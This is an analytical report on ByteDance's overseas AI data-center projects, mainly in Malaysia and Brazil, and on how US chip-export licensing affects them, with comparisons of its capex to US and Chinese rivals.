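In June 2024 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub in the country, along with 1.5 billion ringgit to expand its data centers in Johor. He did not specify how much ByteDance would spend on its own equipment.

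The most important Malaysian project for AI is a plan by Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips for ByteDance's AI research and development outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan in March 2026. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes the chips as "500 GPUs", but the figure must refer to 500 systems of 72 chips each, a rack size that Nvidia sells. At roughly 130 kW a rack, the order would draw about 65 MW.

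Aolani would buy the hardware, worth about $2.5 billion, from the server maker Aivres, so the purchase would count as Aolani's capex. At the time, Aolani was running equipment worth about $100 million.

The B200's TPP, the rule's measure of computing power, is about 36,000, which happens to match the number of chips in the plan:

36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = about 1.3 billion TPP

1.3 billion ÷ 12 million (the threshold) = 108

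The plan is therefore 108 times the threshold, and the license requirement would apply before Aolani had supplied even 1% of the order.

Replacing this capacity in China would take a lot of space. By Epoch's measure, which compares chips on 8-bit operations, 36,000 B200s equal about 80,000 H100s. The Ulanqab campus provides 50% more computing but needs more than three times the power. If Epoch is right about the Huawei chips, a megawatt in Malaysia provides more than twice as much computing as one in Inner Mongolia.

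### Malaysia after the remote access rule

The rule affected financing before it affected hardware. 虎嗅网 cites a report that lenders froze loans for some Southeast Asian projects, but does not name the banks or borrowers. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, expects that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project said that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

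The Chinese AI company Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and an executive told the Herald that a client had canceled plans for 100,000 chips overseas. Nobody has reported that ByteDance canceled the Aolani plan or that Aolani applied for a license.

As the February deadline for licenses approached, a leasing expert told the Herald that operators would keep existing clusters running for now. The expert said local demand in Southeast Asia is too small to replace Chinese tenants if the US government refuses the licenses. Landlords who borrowed to build would then be in financial trouble.

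Malaysia's government has told data centers to obey the US rule, but its most specific order does not cover ByteDance. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators notified that they must not host, lease space to or serve the seven firms, according to Mustaffa.

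MY06 may be safer than the Aolani plan. Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centers with established clients and a wider range of services could avoid the worst effects, and Malaysia hosts many social media and online shopping services. A landlord could probably keep the exempt work behind TikTok's feed even if it lost the AI work.

Residents of Johor, Malaysia, were complaining about data centers' pylons, noise and effect on property before the rule. Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, though much of that demand may never materialize. Mustaffa's former project manager said that operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, half of it for Chinese clients, and that the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. If those clients leave, the grid will face less demand than operators have reserved.

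### Brazil

ByteDance's largest known project outside Asia is at Pecém, an industrial port in Brazil's northeastern state of Ceará. Omnia, a developer owned by the investment firm Patria, is building the first phase, with 20 data halls, about 200 MW of IT load and a total demand of about 300 MW, according to 凤凰网. The investment is about $10 billion. Omnia expects to begin operations in the third quarter of 2027 and has signed a 20-year contract for renewable power.

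Reports of the $10 billion do not give the split between Omnia and ByteDance. The total works out to $50 million per megawatt of IT load, about 15 times the $3.3 million per megawatt that the Datong approval implies. Construction costs more in Brazil than in Shanxi, but far less than 15 times as much, so most of the $10 billion must be for chips and other equipment. Typically, the developer pays for the building and its power supply, and the tenant provides the servers. If that holds at Pecém, ByteDance pays the larger share.

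In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was looking for a developer for a second, larger phase of its data center project at Pecém, Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) also describes the expansion as still under consideration. According to 凤凰网, the company was in early talks about another site of similar size outside Pecém to serve customers in Brazil. It needs a separate site because the tax break at Pecém applies only to exported data services.

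Less than two weeks later, the US rule made Brazil one of the five countries subject to tighter licensing of chip shipments. Pecém's first phase will not open until 2027, so ByteDance probably has few chips there yet. It has not said how much of the campus will run AI models, which would need the restricted chips, and how much will serve TikTok.

### Thailand and Europe

ByteDance has plans in Thailand, but no landlord's filing or government record links the company to AI chips there. In Europe, it rents data centers from Green Mountain in Norway and works with Hyperco and DayOne in Finland, according to 凤凰网. These sites and Oracle's data centers in Texas host TikTok, and there is no public evidence of large-scale AI work at any of them.

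Glomfjord is the clear exception, because a lease of 2,304 B200s has no plausible purpose other than AI. At the same 130 kW a rack, the order would draw only about 4 MW.

SemiAnalysis forecast in September, before the rule, that the big Chinese cloud companies would together double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That implies they lease about 2 GW abroad now, less than half of what ByteDance alone occupies in China. The forecast excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

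### Why the announced sums don't add up to a budget

| Site | Building owner | Chip owner | Size | Status | Main use | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datong, second phase | ByteDance | probably ByteDance | up to 187 MW | partly under construction | AI and cloud | $0.6 billion |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | VNET | possibly ByteDance | 221 MW; 700 MW by late 2027 | operating and growing | AI | $8.4 billion now; $26.5 billion when complete |
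| MY06, Johor | Bridge | unknown | 110 MW planned | first phase open since 2022 | unknown | none |
| Aolani plan, Malaysia | unknown | Aolani | about 65 MW | reported plan | AI | $2.5 billion |
| Pecém, Brazil | Omnia | probably ByteDance | 200 MW | under construction | unclear | $10 billion or $39 billion |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | Nscale | about 4 MW | on lease since May 2025 | AI | none |

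The $10 billion price for Pecém covers only the first phase. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives $39 billion for the full campus, which starts at 200 MW and approaches 1 GW over time.

Four of the sites have a published cost. The total is about $21 billion using the lower figure wherever there are two, and almost $69 billion using the higher one. The higher total is close to Bloomberg's $70 billion for 2026 only by coincidence. Aolani would pay the $2.5 billion, VNET paid for its own buildings, and ByteDance's link to the Ulanqab chips is a guess. The spending also runs from the start of work at Datong to the completion of a Brazilian campus, which may not happen until the 2030s.

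The list is also far from complete. Even if all of Datong's second phase is running, it and the VNET campus come to about 400 MW today, less than a tenth of what SemiAnalysis attributes to ByteDance in China. National totals don't supply the missing figures. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but that covers 86 projects for all kinds of customers, and approved projects may never be built.

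## How the spending compares with rivals' published figures

At $70 billion, ByteDance's 2026 capex would be about half of Meta's and about 9% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend. Under the revised plan of $30 billion that insiders described in May, it would be 4% of the four companies' total, and ByteDance would probably not be China's largest spender. Which of the two figures is used affects the comparison more than any difference in accounting.

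### The figures side by side

Most of the US figures here come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' results. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's November results. It uses the same rate for both years so that exchange-rate changes don't affect the growth rates.

| $ billion | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jul–Sep 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of annual figures |
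|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | – | – | about 25 | 30 to 70 | insiders, unaudited |
| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | – | about 220 | guidance |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51.4 | – | 195–205 | guidance |
| Microsoft | about 35 | about 45 | – | 170 | guidance |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 70–72 | 135–145 | guidance |
| Four US firms | 114 | over 210 | about 410 | 720–740 | spending in 2025, guidance for 2026 |
| Tencent | 1.9 | 12.1 | – | 24.8 (nine months) | results |
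| Alibaba | 4.7 | 7.5 | 18.8 (year to March 2026) | 17.6 (April to September) | results |

The 2025 quarterly figures for the US firms and Tencent are this year's figures divided by the reported growth, except that Microsoft's are the group total minus the other three firms' figures. The $410 billion for 2025 comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Meta's 2025 range is the guidance it gave that October, according to Newsday, and Alibaba's annual figure comes from BOFIT's weekly review of the Chinese economy (2026).

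The ratios to the four US firms are:

25 ÷ 410 = 6% in 2025

70 ÷ 740 = 9% in 2026, on the highest figure for ByteDance

30 ÷ 740 = 4% in 2026, on the May plan

ByteDance therefore gained on the US group only if it spent well above the May plan. The $70 billion is about 50% of Meta's guidance, 41% of Microsoft's and 32% of Amazon's, so Aesop Academy was generous to place it in "roughly the same capex tier as Meta and Microsoft". It equals what Meta, the smallest spender of the four, expected to spend in 2025, so on the highest figure ByteDance is about a year behind Meta.

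The US companies may also miss their guidance. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September and would have to spend at least another $49 billion in the last quarter to meet its guidance, 41% more than it spent in the third. But such a miss would change the ratio by less than a percentage point.

Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. The highest figure that ByteDance's managers discussed for 2027, $100 billion, would be 10% of that, so the ratio of ByteDance's spending to theirs would barely change.

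### Spending as a share of revenue

ByteDance's first-half revenue of about $120 billion comes to $240 billion over a full year, and $70 billion would be 29% of that.

ByteDance had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, so its capex of $25 billion was about 12.5% of revenue. The May plan of $30 billion would also be 12.5% of 2026 revenue, while $70 billion would be more than double that share.

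Meta is the best comparison because it is the same size as ByteDance and also depends on advertising around a feed. Its first-half revenue was $117.1 billion. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports nine-month revenue of $181.7 billion, and Meta forecasts $73 billion to $76 billion for the last quarter. Its capex guidance is therefore 53% to 57% of expected revenue for the year. Alphabet's capex was 40% of its revenue in the third quarter, based on the $127.6 billion revenue figure in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

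Tencent spent 39% of its revenue on capex in the same quarter but only about 28% over nine months, because so much of its spending came late in that period. At $70 billion, ByteDance's capex would be about the same share of revenue as Tencent's and about half of Meta's share.

Meta can spend more because its profit margin is higher. It made $52.5 billion in profit over nine months, a margin of 29%, even after a legal settlement that cost nearly $10 billion. ByteDance's margin fell to about 16.7% in the first half, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which cites The Information. Meta's capex is about 2 times its annualized profit, and ByteDance's $70 billion would be almost as high, at 1.75 times.

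### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent recorded capex of 166.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, close to its total for the previous three years, according to Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026), another reprint of the Herald's investigation. Almost half of the nine-month total came in the third quarter, when capex rose 527% from a year earlier. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Tencent's capex for the year will be about 247 billion yuan ($37 billion).

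That is more than the 200 billion yuan in ByteDance's May plan, although the plan was for "more than" that amount. ByteDance's reputation as China's largest spender thus depends on the higher figures, Bloomberg's $70 billion and the outside expert's 450 billion yuan. If those are right, ByteDance would nearly match Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, which would spend a little under 500 billion yuan at their latest quarterly rates. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* reported that ByteDance also nearly matched the three combined in 2024, based on an estimate that it spent 80 billion yuan.

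Alibaba's capex for July to September was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from a year earlier but down about 25% from 67.7 billion in the previous three months, according to ITBear's *阿里巴巴单季资本开支504.77亿元 加码AI算力基建*. Alibaba mentions uneven purchasing cycles, so one quarter's fall means little. More tellingly, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that Alibaba might lower its long-term goal of 20 GW of data-center capacity, according to 凤凰网. Brokers quoted by the financial site CFi call this a change of pace and expect heavy building to last into the first half of 2028.

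Reports about Tencent's 2027 spending conflict. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts on 18 November that quarterly cash capex would stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline. Two weeks later, according to 凤凰网's summary, Reuters reported that Tencent's overall spending should be lower in 2027 than in 2026. A person close to the company told the Herald that Tencent was closing loss-making businesses to free up money for chips. The two forecasts may cover different spending. Mitchell expects prepayments to suppliers to fall, so a total that includes them could shrink while capex itself stays high. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and services in 2027, and it may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers.

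Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that China's AI capex will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the 2025 total. Rhodium doesn't make clear whether this includes ByteDance. Its list of 13 surveyed firms omits ByteDance, yet it calls ByteDance's upgraded plan the largest contributor to this year's growth. If the total includes ByteDance's spending at $70 billion, ByteDance accounts for about half of it. If not, adding ByteDance brings the Chinese total to over $200 billion, or about 26% of Rhodium's $800 billion figure for the United States, instead of the 15–20% that Rhodium reports.

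### How comparable the figures are

Leasing probably makes ByteDance's spending look smaller than it is, though US firms also rent heavily. Moody's counts about $1.2 trillion of data-center lease commitments at six of them, including over $820 billion for leases that have not begun, according to Caixin Global (2026). But some of their leases are included in capex. Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). For Microsoft's June quarter, Caixin Global gives $31.9 billion, while Fitzgerald's totals imply about $41 billion, probably because of finance leases. If the insiders' figure for ByteDance already includes rent, this bias disappears.

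Timing could instead inflate ByteDance's figure. Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capex in the third quarter, a quarter more than the 65.1 billion it paid in cash. In the second quarter, it included about 51 billion yuan of AI prepayments in operating cash flow rather than capex. Nobody has said whether ByteDance's $70 billion refers to orders, deliveries or payments. If it refers to orders, it overstates what ByteDance spends within the year, especially when chips arrive late.

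**Spending on things other than AI** inflates the US total, mostly because of Amazon. AWS, its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%, but those amounts give 65%.) Counting only 65% of Amazon's annual budget would raise ByteDance's share of the four-firm total from 9% to nearly 11%. The true correction is smaller, because ByteDance also buys servers to store and stream videos.

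**Chip prices** exaggerate every company's spending growth. Memory costs were one reason for ByteDance's increase in May, Alibaba also cites component prices, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028. Prices affect the 2026 ratio less because US companies buy memory in the same market. They probably make ByteDance's spending look slightly larger by comparison, because export controls leave it with fewer sellers to bargain with.

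**Computing per dollar** is likely the largest correction, and it is unfavorable to ByteDance. Land and construction cost less in China, according to Moody's, but chips are most of the bill. Chinese companies used to spend 50–75% of their capex on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs. They are now replacing these with weaker domestic ones. Epoch AI's estimates for the VNET campus in Ulanqab work out to about $68,000 for computing equal to one Nvidia H100, compared with about $31,000 for the hardware in the Aolani plan for Malaysia. The Malaysian figure excludes the building, but the building would have to cost nearly $3 billion, more than the chips inside it, to close the gap. The comparison is rough because Epoch's identification of the Huawei chips is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a dollar spent on domestic chips buys ByteDance much less computing than a US company gets for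 a dollar.

National figures are consistent with this. Moody's cites International Energy Agency estimates that China had 28 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2025 and the United States had 52 GW. China has more than half as much power available for computers as the United States, but only about a fifth as much AI investment.

### Whether the gap is decisive

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks money will hold China back more than chips in the long run. The annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models is about $10.7 billion, less than 8% of this year's capex. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about ten times that revenue. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *China’s AI financing gap* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the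 companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up. The founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models."

US cash flows have collapsed too, which weakens this argument. Rhodium reports that cash flows at five US companies fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The US companies have covered the difference by selling bonds, which Chinese companies have hardly started to do. Even DeepSeek's case is ambiguous. The Herald describes it as the lab least short of cash, having recently raised more than 100 billion yuan, and says its founder has repeatedly named computing as the real constraint.

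Wright's argument also fits ByteDance less well than its rivals. ByteDance's AI products bring in about $4 billion a year, according to 虎嗅网, which is under 6% of $70 billion. Doubao earns less than 1 million yuan a day. But Douyin takes in an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising, and banks offered ByteDance more than it first asked for, so money is a less immediate problem than finding good chips to buy.

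The opposing view is that Chinese companies can achieve more with less spending. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the top Claude models, according to estimates from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, cited by Huxiu. Lau says domestic chips can fully support Tencent's inference. Tencent expects that opening its new WeChat assistant to all 1.4 billion users would cost less per quarter than its Yuanbao chatbot did earlier this year. Huang Shan, a strategy director at Lenovo's infrastructure business in China, told the Herald that domestic chips could match Nvidia's H200 in 2027.

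Chinese companies sell their models at thin margins, so low prices may reflect competition more than efficiency. Matching the H200 in 2027 would still leave China behind the chips US companies use now. But the case for using domestic chips for inference is good, because Tencent already serves users on them.

An industry veteran told the Herald that Chinese developers training on 10,000 H200s took six months to produce a new model last year, while foreign rivals with newer chips now take two or three. Lau admits that Tencent's next model will take longer because of the US rule, and Moonshot has warned that its release cycle could lengthen from six months to more than a year.

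ByteDance has the biggest reported AI budget in China, but 虎嗅网's September comparison ranks its models behind those of Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonshot cannot afford to build a large cluster of its own, yet its Kimi K3 is the largest open model in the world.
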